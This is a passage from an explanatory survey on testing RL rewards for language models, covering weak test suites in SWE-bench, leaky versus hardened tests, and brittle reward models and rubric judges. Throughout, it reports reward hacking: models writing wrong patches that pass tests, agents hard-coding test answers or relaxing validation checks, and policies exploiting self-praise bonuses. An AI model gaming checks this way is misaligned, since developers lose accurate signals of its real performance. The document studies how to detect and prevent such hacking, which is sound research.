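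This last problem comes from designing rewards by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward. A designer who judges a reward by the agent it produces can't easily separate the quality of the reward from the quirks of the algorithm that trained the agent.

### Rankings instead of a true reward

Muslimani and colleagues developed a score that needs neither a trained policy nor a true reward. A person ranks some trajectories, and the score compares this ranking with the reward's. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings, Q pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, the score is

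$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The score measures how closely a reward's ranking of options matches a person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In one example, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips and completes the rest safely earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The safe trip, staying parked, the crash and this policy form six pairs. The reward orders the other five correctly, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

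The score is useful for comparing rewards, but it gives every disagreement the same weight. With more trajectories in the ranking, a reward could score close to 1 and still make a 10% chance of a crash acceptable. In specification testing, that one counterexample would be enough to reject the specification.

Two small studies suggest that the score helps designers. In one, 11 practitioners compared pairs of rewards for the food-and-water game and picked the better one 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so it was more reliable than a person's would be. In the other, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers judged the landings by watching video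 clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on target 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% otherwise. Designers still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the score, and 50 times without it.

Language models now write rewards too, usually in a loop of writing, training and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight passed the checks before training, but the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. A method called CARD uses a stricter check, which requires a new reward to rank successful trajectories above failed ones. These trajectories come from earlier rounds of training, so CARD can't check the first reward this way.

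Handwritten benchmark rewards also have flaws. Some of the rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl give high scores to strange movements. Nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that training was not the cause, the researchers wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. A tester could have written the same scripts before anyone trained a policy. Judging the results is harder when the movements are less bizarre. Across the benchmarks, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a policy completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it did so naturally.

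## Testing rewards computed by a program

A program is easier to judge than a simulated humanoid's walk. It either passes its tests or fails, a computer can run the tests without human help, and often somebody has already written a correct solution. A test suite is also a kind of specification, so it can be too weak or too strong.

Test suites tend to be weak because they cover only the inputs someone chose. Suppose a task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests require that 1 and 2 give 2 and that 3 and 5 give 5. A program that always returns the second number passes both. A tester can look for such gaps by running wrong programs against the suite to see whether any pass, just as LeetProof tests a postcondition by checking whether it accepts wrong outputs.

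### Wrong patches that pass the tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applies this to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task describes a problem with a project's code, and an AI system has to write a patch that fixes it. The patch succeeds if it passes the project's own tests.

Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for incorrect patches that would still pass the tests, then ran the tests on them. In two further rounds, Rajan also gave the model the logs of its failed attempts. The first round produced a passing patch for 9 of 49 tasks, and the later rounds added 5, for a total of 14 (about 29%). Running the model cost $6.04. Rajan also audited R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments for training, allowing one attempt per task. The wrong patch passed the tests in 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

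These are small samples. If the 49 tasks were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. The tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so they are weak evidence about the other ten. A more capable attacker might have found wrong patches where Claude Sonnet 4 found none. But running the tests confirms only that a patch passes, and the patch may not be wrong if the model didn't follow its instructions.

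To see whether weak tests inflate benchmark scores, Rajan used the published results of 134 submissions on the same 49 tasks. Human developers had rated the difficulty of each task. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35. The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

Rajan's 95% confidence interval, 11.8 to 16.5 points, is too narrow for a conclusion about weak tests in general. It reflects variation between submissions, but they all attempted the same few tasks. On 14 tasks, 14 points is equivalent to passing two more of them. Suppose the pass rates of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of a difference between 14 tasks and 35 others is then

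$$30 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{14} + \tfrac{1}{35}} \approx 9.5 \text{ points}$$

so a gap of 14 points could plausibly come from the choice of tasks. Difficulty may also explain more of the gap than the ratings capture, since the gap was 25.6 points before Rajan allowed for difficulty. And a higher pass rate doesn't show that the extra passing patches were wrong. They might be correct solutions to easier tasks.

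Rajan also cites OpenAI's February 2026 announcement that 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models failed had flawed tests. This figure isn't comparable with Rajan's 29%, because it covers only failed tasks. It may also reflect a different flaw. Rajan looked for tests that are too weak, whereas tests that are too strong should be especially common among failed tasks, because they make correct solutions fail.

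### Repairing a weak test suite

When an audit finds a wrong patch that passes a task's tests, the obvious repair is to add a test that the patch fails. Rajan had a language model write such tests for 11 tasks that needed repair. An AI judge then read each test to decide whether it would catch the wrong patch, and judged 10 of the 11 tasks fixed.

Rajan then checked eight of the approved tests by running them. One worked as intended, six failed on the correct solution, and one was inconclusive. Some of the six contained simple programming errors, and others checked for the opposite of what the function was supposed to do. Tests like these would make the reward far too strict, because even the reference solution would receive no reward.

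Rajan therefore added a step that first runs every new test on the reference solution, as LeetProof checks that a postcondition accepts the expected output. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed this check. Discarding the bad tests alone would have left 3 of the 11 tasks repaired. Letting the model try again raised this to 9. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a request for tests of a different kind.

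The figure of 9 still relies on the AI judge's opinion that each remaining test would catch the wrong patch. Running each test on that patch would have settled the question. A test that accepts the reference solution may still be too strong and reject a correct patch that solves the problem in another way.

### Training on leaky and hardened tests

Rajan didn't claim that repairing the tests would produce better models, and named a direct training comparison as the next step. Zhang made that comparison on much shorter tasks, using the 250 Python exercises. An audit had located their false positives before training. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, rewarding one for passing the original "leaky" tests and the other for passing the larger, "hardened" set. Training was otherwise the same. Zhang ran the comparison with five random seeds and had registered the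 main analyses in advance.

From its 16 samples per exercise, the audit calculated a score:

$$\text{leakiness} = \frac{\text{samples that pass the original tests but fail the hardened set}}{\text{samples that pass the original tests}}$$

For example, if 10 of the 16 samples pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the hardened set, the leakiness is 0.4.

The score was above zero for 77 exercises. On these, 45.9% of the programs that earned reward during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The rank correlation between leakiness and the rate of false positives was 0.80, and it barely changed when Zhang controlled for exercise difficulty. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.70 for two other small models.

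Yet the hardened tests gave an advantage of only 0.20 points on new exercises, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a gap below 1.5 points. That threshold was rather generous, because training itself raised the scores by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, and even a loss of 0.75 would be a substantial part of that gain.

The hardened tests had flaws too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the first model's training and found that only 47.6% were definitely wrong programs. Many of the others were correct programs that a faulty test had rejected, or had failed on inputs that the exercise didn't require them to handle. The first estimate was 68.8%, but it fell as Zhang identified more such cases. The hardened tests also made the opposite error, as 1.4% of the programs they rewarded failed the original tests. An audit that uses the larger test set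 as its oracle can therefore report about twice as many wrong programs as there are.

### Why the leaky tests did little harm

The training algorithm is part of the explanation. Zhang used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same task. The model writes eight programs, and each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

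Suppose three of the eight programs are correct, two are false positives and three fail both sets of tests. The average reward is 5/8 with the leaky tests and 3/8 with the hardened ones, which gives these advantages:

| Program | Leaky tests | Hardened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| False positive | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| Fails both sets | −0.625 | −0.375 |

The leaky tests give false positives the same reward as correct programs. All the reinforcement goes to wrong programs only if the group contains no correct program. For the main model, this happened in 11.9% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests.

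Even so, Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes. On 9 of the 11 most persistent problem exercises, these mistakes were at least as common among the untrained models' samples that passed the leaky tests as they were after training. Zhang also trained the other two models for twice as long and again found no growth, although one of those experiments would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

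By contrast, Egashira and colleagues' models lost almost all their accuracy when any answer containing "python" earned reward. The results probably differ because this one trick earned reward on every problem, whereas each of Zhang's exercises had its own gap. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, the 55 wrong programs that earned reward were all different. Training can reinforce a single trick that works everywhere much more easily than many unrelated mistakes.

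### What the audit was worth

Fixing the tests that the audit identified would have made this model hardly any better at new exercises, but it would have removed the inflation in the reward, making the reward a much better measure of progress. The repairs could also have taken fairly little work, because 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the false positives. Leakiness scores from the three models correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 with one another, so one audit might be enough for several models.

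There is weak evidence that training on leaky tests did some harm, limited to leaky exercises. Zhang also scored the new exercises for leakiness. On the 47 that scored above zero, the model trained on hardened tests was 1.6 points ahead, while on another 81 with no measured leakiness it had almost no advantage. But five exercises accounted for 60% of the gap, and one of the other models showed the opposite pattern.

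A leakiness score of zero can be misleading when few samples pass. For one exercise, the audit found no false positives among four passing samples, but over half of the programs that later earned reward were false positives. If the true rate was 60%, all four would be correct only about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). That is unlikely for any one exercise, but much less surprising across hundreds of them. Another 21 exercises had no score because none of their samples passed. Training produced many more programs, which exposed gaps in 74 exercises where the audit had found no false positives. Including these barely changed the overall rate of false positives, so the audit had mostly missed rare errors.

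All of this relied on a second, larger test suite. A developer without one might ask an AI model to read the programs instead. Zhang tried this on programs written by two of the small models. Shown a correct program and a false positive that was really wrong, GPT-5.6 would rate the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged its own programs, the figure was only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on the same programs, so they were probably just harder to judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was probably not favouring its own work. The study covers only two such models and one benchmark, but it suggests that an oracle good enough to catch a weak model's mistakes may not be good enough to catch a strong model's.

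### Searching for exploits before training

A coding agent can open files and run commands over many steps, which gives it other ways to earn reward without solving the task. For example, it might find and copy a published fix. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code solutions to the automated tests or exploit the tests themselves. A tester therefore has to check the agent's whole environment as well as the test suite.

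*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes how the team prepared environments for training two large models. The team checked the tests first. A coding agent attempted each coding task four times, and a second agent worked out what a correct solution required and judged the attempts independently. If its verdict differed from the tests' result, the tests might be too weak or too strong. If a task had a reference solution, the team also ran the tests eight times to check that the results were stable.

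The team then removed leftover files that could reveal a solution and restricted network access. Next, an exploit-seeking agent, guided by examples from earlier experiments, searched each environment for remaining shortcuts. It found many that the team had never seen during training. The team closed these gaps and ran the agent again, repeating the process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

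Asking an agent to look for exploits can reveal far more than watching its ordinary behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types of exploit. Both models found about 35% of the exploits when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. An audit of Qwen's ordinary attempts would have missed most of the exploits it could find.

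A search that finds no exploits does not prove that there are none. In the same experiment, both models missed about two-thirds of the exploits even when they were looking for them. A stronger agent should find more. Repeating the search also helps, unless the agent misses the same kinds of exploit every time.

Xiaomi's team kept auditing during training because a model that is still learning may find shortcuts that the screening agent did not. The team regularly reviewed records of the model's attempts and used what it found to improve the environments. An AI grader also set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or external answer. Confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training runs.

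That is a low rate, but each training step involved about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The figure also leaves out any cases that the auditors missed. MIRI quotes a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. In the other 28%, an auditor would have to recognise the exploit from the model's actions. The low rate also can't be credited to the screening alone, because before reinforcement learning the team had trained the models on examples in which a model notices such behaviour and corrects it.

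When rewarded only for passing tests, the team's models increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors or relaxed validation checks as training went on. This was less of a problem when a grader also compared the quality of the passing solutions. Zhang's rate of false positives stayed constant, but those came from small models writing short programs. For agents on longer tasks, a sample taken before training may be a poor guide to what the reward will later encourage.

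### Rewarding a model for writing specifications

In *SpecRL*, a language model earns reward for writing specifications, so the same flaw can appear in both the specification and the reward. The model receives a working Dafny program and has to add a specification, along with any hints that the prover needs. It earns 0.05 for readable Dafny code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, and 0.30 more if Dafny proves that the program satisfies the specification. Up to 0.50 more depends on how many wrong outputs the specification rejects:

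$$r = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs tried}}$$

The wrong outputs are mutations of the program's own outputs, as in LeetProof. A language model suggests inputs, the program runs on them, and the language model changes the results. The 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in total.

One example is a program that returns the largest number in an array of non-negative integers, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3, and for the empty array, the wrong output is 99. Before any penalty, the reward would treat different specifications as follows:

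| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt that compiles but can't be proved | Not tested | 0.20 |
| Always true | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| The result is at least −1 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| For a non-empty array, the result is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| As above, and the result is in the array | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |

A specification that is always true earns more than twice as much reward as a serious attempt that the prover can't verify, so the model could drift towards vacuous specifications. To prevent this, *SpecRL* gives zero reward for vacuous statements such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. The experiments that removed parts of the reward kept this penalty, so they don't show how much drift it prevents. The penalty also misses specifications that are nearly useless but not vacuous, such as "the result is at least −1", which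 would still earn 0.50.

The experiments show why the reward needs both a proof and wrong outputs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward wrote specifications that rejected 22.2% of the wrong outputs on average. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the figure fell to 19.1%. Without the reward for a successful proof, it rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications could be proved than before reinforcement learning began. A specification can reject every wrong output by rejecting all outputs, including the correct one. The proof guards against this, as the expected-output check does in LeetProof.

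*SpecRL* also compared its method with a reward based on reference specifications, which gave full credit to any specification provably at least as strong as the reference. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference says only that a result of true implies that the item is in the list, so it accepts false even when the item is there. Feng and colleagues' example of sorted and rotated arrays has the same mistake. A model trained with the reference-based reward corrected the mistake only for the first position in the list. Its specification still accepted false when the item appeared later, but it received full credit because it was stronger than the reference. Of eight wrong outputs, the reference rejected two and the model's specification rejected five. Under *SpecRL*'s reward, the model could still have received a higher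 reward by rejecting the other three.

*SpecRL* uses the program as its oracle, so an output counts as wrong if the program doesn't produce it. If a program meant to find the largest number returned the smallest instead, its output for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] would be 1. The right answer, 5, could then appear among the outputs labelled wrong, and the model would get a higher reward for a specification that rejected it.

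## Testing reward models learned from human preferences

A tester can usually compare a reward computed by a program with something else, such as a reference solution or a larger test suite. Testers have no such comparison for a reward model learned from human preferences, because developers train these models only when nobody can write down what makes a response good.

A reward model learned from human preferences can be treated as the specification, with the policy as the program that training builds to satisfy it. The tester then has to compare the specification with what people want, as LeetProof does using expected outputs. The reward model can also be treated as a program meant to calculate which responses people prefer. The tester then has to compare that program with a specification of human preferences, which nobody has written. In both cases, the test needs a further statement of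 what people want that comes from outside the reward model.

People can say which of two answers they prefer, but a property-based test needs a general statement that a computer can check on every generated case. "People prefer accurate answers" is general enough, but a computer can't check it without knowing which answers are accurate.

### Testing on held-out comparisons

Developers usually test a reward model on human comparisons that they kept out of its training data. The model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the person chose. These comparisons normally come from the same people, following the same instructions and judging the same kinds of response, so they share the biases of the training data.

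If people chose the longer response in 70% of the training pairs, a reward model that only counts words would be right about 70% of the time on the held-out pairs too. The longer responses may have been better on average because they covered more of the question. In that case, word count is a useful measure of quality until a policy learns to pad its answers. Or people may just have been impressed by length. The held-out choices would then contain the same mistake as the training choices, and collecting more of them wouldn't reveal it.

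*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) distinguishes causal features, such as accuracy and relevance, which determine how good a response is, from spurious features, such as length and formatting, which only tend to accompany quality in the data. Ordinary training on comparisons doesn't require a reward model to tell the two apart.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found an obvious formatting cue in RewardBench, a popular benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. In every mathematics item, the better response put its final answer in a box, and the worse one put it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model could therefore get every item right without understanding any mathematics. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one leading model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, while another's hardly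 changed, although the two had scored almost the same on the original benchmark.

### When a request has many good answers

LeetProof tests whether a postcondition is too weak by checking whether it accepts any output other than the expected one. Most requests to a language model have no equivalent check. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the request is for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the preferred response is "Dolphin and shark." A tester who mutates this by replacing one word might get "Dolphin and octopus", which is just as good, or "Dolphin and pigeon", which is wrong. The tester can't determine from the mutation alone whether the new response is still correct.

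A tester can replace the uniqueness check with changes that certainly make a response worse. Since no particular score marks a response as acceptable, the test compares the two versions. Let r(x, y) be the score for response y to request x, and let d(y) be the response after such a change. The property to test is

$$r(x, y) > r(x, d(y))$$

For the ocean question, d could replace a sea animal with a land animal or delete one of the two names. The property doesn't require "Dolphin and shark" to be the only good answer, or even the best one.

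Several projects use tests of this kind. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting language models that act as judges, describes an earlier benchmark called FBI, which inserts known defects into responses and checks whether a judge detects them. MAWILE requires every change to come with a statement of how it should affect the verdict. This is useful because the right effect depends on the request. For example, deleting a sentence ruins a two-sentence proof but may improve a rambling email.

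Srivastava and colleagues put such pairs into the training data instead. A language model lists the features that matter for a question, then rewrites a response to make one of them worse while changing little else. The reward model learns to prefer the original. The researchers also train it to ignore irrelevant differences by attaching two responses to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. For example, "Dolphin and shark" and a longer list of sea animals are equally useless to someone who asked how to boil an egg. The full method raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

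Degraded responses can mislead a tester, though. Deleting a fact also makes a response shorter, so a reward model that only counts words would pass the test. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features may change along with the intended one. A careful tester would replace the fact with a false statement of the same length.

These tests also leave out most comparisons. They establish that "Dolphin and shark" beats "Dolphin and pigeon", but not whether it should beat a response that also explains where dolphins live.

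### Changes that shouldn't matter

The tester can also use metamorphic relations, like the one for shuffled lists, to make changes that should have no effect. Wu and colleagues applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench and tested ten of its leading reward models from December 2024. Nine transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a random web link. Ten imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

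Requiring a response to keep exactly the same score after a change would be too strict. Wrapping a response in quotation marks, for example, makes it look slightly odd, so a lower score may be fair. The researchers therefore usually changed both responses in a pair and checked whether the same one still scored higher, since a change that is equally bad for both should not affect their ranking.

The table gives the loss of accuracy for seven of the transformations, in percentage points. A negative loss is a gain.

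| Transformation | Median loss | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 0 | −4 to 2 |
| Shorten code without changing what it does | 2 | −3 to 18 |
| Replace letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard | 5 | −6 to 17 |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 10.5 | −1 to 23 |
| Encode the request in a simple cipher | 20.5 | 5 to 64 |
| Append the other response's code where it will never run | 48.5 | 17 to 78 |
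| Label good code "bad" and bad code "good" | 60 | 35 to 86 |

With the misleading labels, eight of the ten models did worse than chance, choosing the better code less than half the time. Labelling *both* programs "bad" usually made little difference, but it raised one model's accuracy from 70% to 91%. This is also a sign of brittleness, since such a label should not help. The original benchmark was also a poor guide to which model was best. Of the seven models that output a score, the one most accurate on that benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

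Some failures may come from the transformation rather than the reward model. Converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer answers the question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the natural variations don't always preserve meaning, and they checked the paraphrases only on a small scale. A test case with a wrong expected output carries the same risk. The code examples are more convincing because the appended lines come after the program has already returned its result.

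Such tests work better where correctness is known. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests models that score reasoning step by step. It changes the reasoning in ways that preserve the final answer and its correctness, so correctness cannot explain any resulting change in the score. The framework measures increases in individual scores separately from the link between scores and correctness, because a model can inflate scores without changing that link.

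### A model that gives every response the same score

A reward model that gives every response a score of 5 would pass every test that requires a score to stay the same, because a paraphrase, a translation and a response full of typing errors would all get 5. It would also do perfectly on Wu and colleagues' measure of robustness. It never scores the better response higher, so its accuracy would be 0% both before and after each transformation.

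This model is the equivalent of a postcondition that is always true, and a policy trained on its scores could do anything at all.

The constant model fails every test with a degraded response, since 5 isn't greater than 5. But those tests don't rule out similar models. A model that subtracted a point for each defect on the tester's list and ignored everything else would pass both kinds of test and still give a brilliant essay and a dull one the same score.

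Real training can drift in the same direction. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. If s is the human rating, the model minimises

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + 10\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

Suppose the rating is 4. A model that scores the response 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5 has a penalty of 0.25 + 10 = 10.25. A model that scores both 3 is further from the human rating but has a penalty of only 1. Giving every response the same score would make the second term zero, and only the first term prevents the model from doing so.

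The accuracies on RewardBench were as follows, before and after the transformations:

| Part of benchmark | Ordinary training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Training with paraphrases reduced the drop in accuracy from original to transformed items in all four parts, and it helped with transformations that the model had never seen in training. But some of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items. This accounted for 3.1 points of the 7.4-point reduction for chat. For safety, the model became less accurate on the transformed items too, so a tester who looked only at the size of the drop would mistake worse performance for an improvement.

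Wu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the new model was more useful. They generated 64 responses to each request and kept the one the new model scored highest. In the most favourable comparison, a language-model judge preferred the new model's choice 59% of the time. This is a modest gain, and its measurement relies on another AI model's judgement.

Transformations are also less informative as tests once a model has been trained on them. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of neural networks for managing power grids, points out that such training changes the objective. If the trained network then passes a finite set of tests, this is evidence only about that version of the network and those inputs.

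### Scoring every possible one-token answer

All these tests use a sample of responses, so they can miss flaws outside it. When answers are very short, a tester can check every one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took this idea from a programmer's argument for testing mathematical functions on all four billion values of a common number format. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token as an answer. A token is a word, part of a word or other short piece of text. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

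Two reward models from the same developer gave different results. One ranked "LOVE" and similar words highest, and also gave a high score to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave extremely low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses used to teach a model to avoid harm.

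To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had compared pairs of things, people and concepts about 1.8 million times. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which has the same formula as Muslimani and colleagues' score for rankings of trajectories. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The average between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

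Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra". The website's users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users' ranking isn't a proper oracle, because they are volunteers who saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

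All ten models also gave higher scores to more common English words when rating answers for the best thing ever. This could be because positive words are common, and the effect remained in only two models after the researchers controlled for each word's sentiment. But for the *worst* thing ever, it remained in eight. A word's frequency has little to do with whether it names something terrible, so this looks like a real flaw.

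A word that scores high as the best thing should score low as the worst thing. The tester can check this property without specifying an expected answer to either question. A few words score high as both. This is reasonable for some of them, such as "depends", which could answer either question, but not for "sonder".

Exhaustive testing covers every possible answer, but only for one request at a time and only when the answers are tiny. With 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token answers, so Christian and colleagues had to use a guided search for longer answers. Even a complete list of scores doesn't show which ones are wrong. The researchers could recognise that ranking a group of people near the bottom was a flaw, but nobody can say whether "freedom" should score higher than "love".

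Some of these flaws may come from the underlying language model rather than the human comparisons. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model ranked tokens more similarly, even after accounting for their positions on RewardBench. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up, supports this explanation with controlled training experiments. A developer could therefore carefully inspect every comparison in the training data and still end up with a biased reward model.

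### Written rubrics and language-model judges

Some developers write down part of what they want. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular request, each with a weight. A language model acts as judge and decides which criteria a response meets. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{total weight of criteria met}}{\text{total weight of all criteria}}$$

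Suppose a medical question has three criteria. The response should recommend drinking fluids (weight 3), say when to see a doctor and why (weight 5), and mention rest (weight 2). A response that recommends fluids and rest but doesn't mention doctors scores 5/10, or 0.5.

A rubric is partly a specification, since a response either meets a criterion or doesn't. The judge is the program that applies the rubric, and either one can fail without the other. The judge may misapply a criterion. For example, if the rubric requires a response to say when and why to see a doctor, the judge may accept one that says only when, and raise the reward to 1. The rubric may also be too weak. If a response adds three paragraphs of false claims about vitamins, even a perfect judge will leave the reward unchanged, because no criterion forbids them.

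In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models provided reference verdicts. Before training, they compared each judge's verdicts with the reference verdicts on the untrained model's responses. During training, they measured how often all three reference models disagreed with the judge about criteria it had newly counted as met.

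| Judge | Subject | False positives before training | Newly met criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The false-positive rate is a share of all the judge's verdicts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. Still, the test before training identified the worse judge, though it gave no indication that the weak judge's errors would become more common as the model learned to exploit them. The *kinds* of error stayed much the same throughout, and the most common was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A tester could therefore have used the untrained model's responses to write tests for the main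 weaknesses.

Using the stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, frontier models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. This evidence is limited because each setting had only one training run and the judges without rubrics may have biases of their own.

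Adding false or irrelevant paragraphs to a good response would have exposed this weakness before training, because the reward would hardly have fallen. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates similar tests of the judge. It checks that the verdict changes after it rewrites a response to clearly violate the rubric, and stays the same after it paraphrases or reformats one. But rewrites that violate the rubric can only test the criteria the rubric includes.

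In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge deliberately. One judge scored responses against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular irrelevant feature. The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters on instruction-following and health tasks, and recorded when it began to exploit each bonus:

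| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

The model exploited the bonus for self-praise in six of the eight settings, and its real performance fell. Ordinary training raised its score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

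How soon the model exploited a feature depended partly on how the feature was related to successful responses. During the first 60 steps, before the model exploited any of the features, those it would exploit earliest were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise was much less common in successful responses, so learning the task initially worked against it. A tester could measure these associations early to judge which biases are most urgent, though six cases are too few to rely on.

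A simple test would have found all eight flaws before training. For example, adding a sentence of self-praise to an otherwise unchanged response should barely change the reward, but here it would have added about 0.5. One such test can expose a flaw that the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit, provided that the tester thinks of self-praise. The policy never exploited two of the bonuses, so a training run without exploitation doesn't prove that the reward is sound.

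Developers can also have the judge score fewer criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check criteria wherever possible. A program can reliably count words or verify a format, so developers can apply the tests for program-computed rewards to those criteria. They still need the judge for criteria such as whether an explanation is clear.

### Do failed tests predict worse training?

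Tests can expose flaws in a reward model even if they can't prove it correct. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models by making five kinds of change to requests, such as typing errors and irrelevant links, and five kinds to responses, such as synonyms and translation. For each pair of responses, they compared the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred response before and after the change. This can reveal a problem even when the model still ranks the preferred response higher, for example if the probability falls from 95% to 55%.

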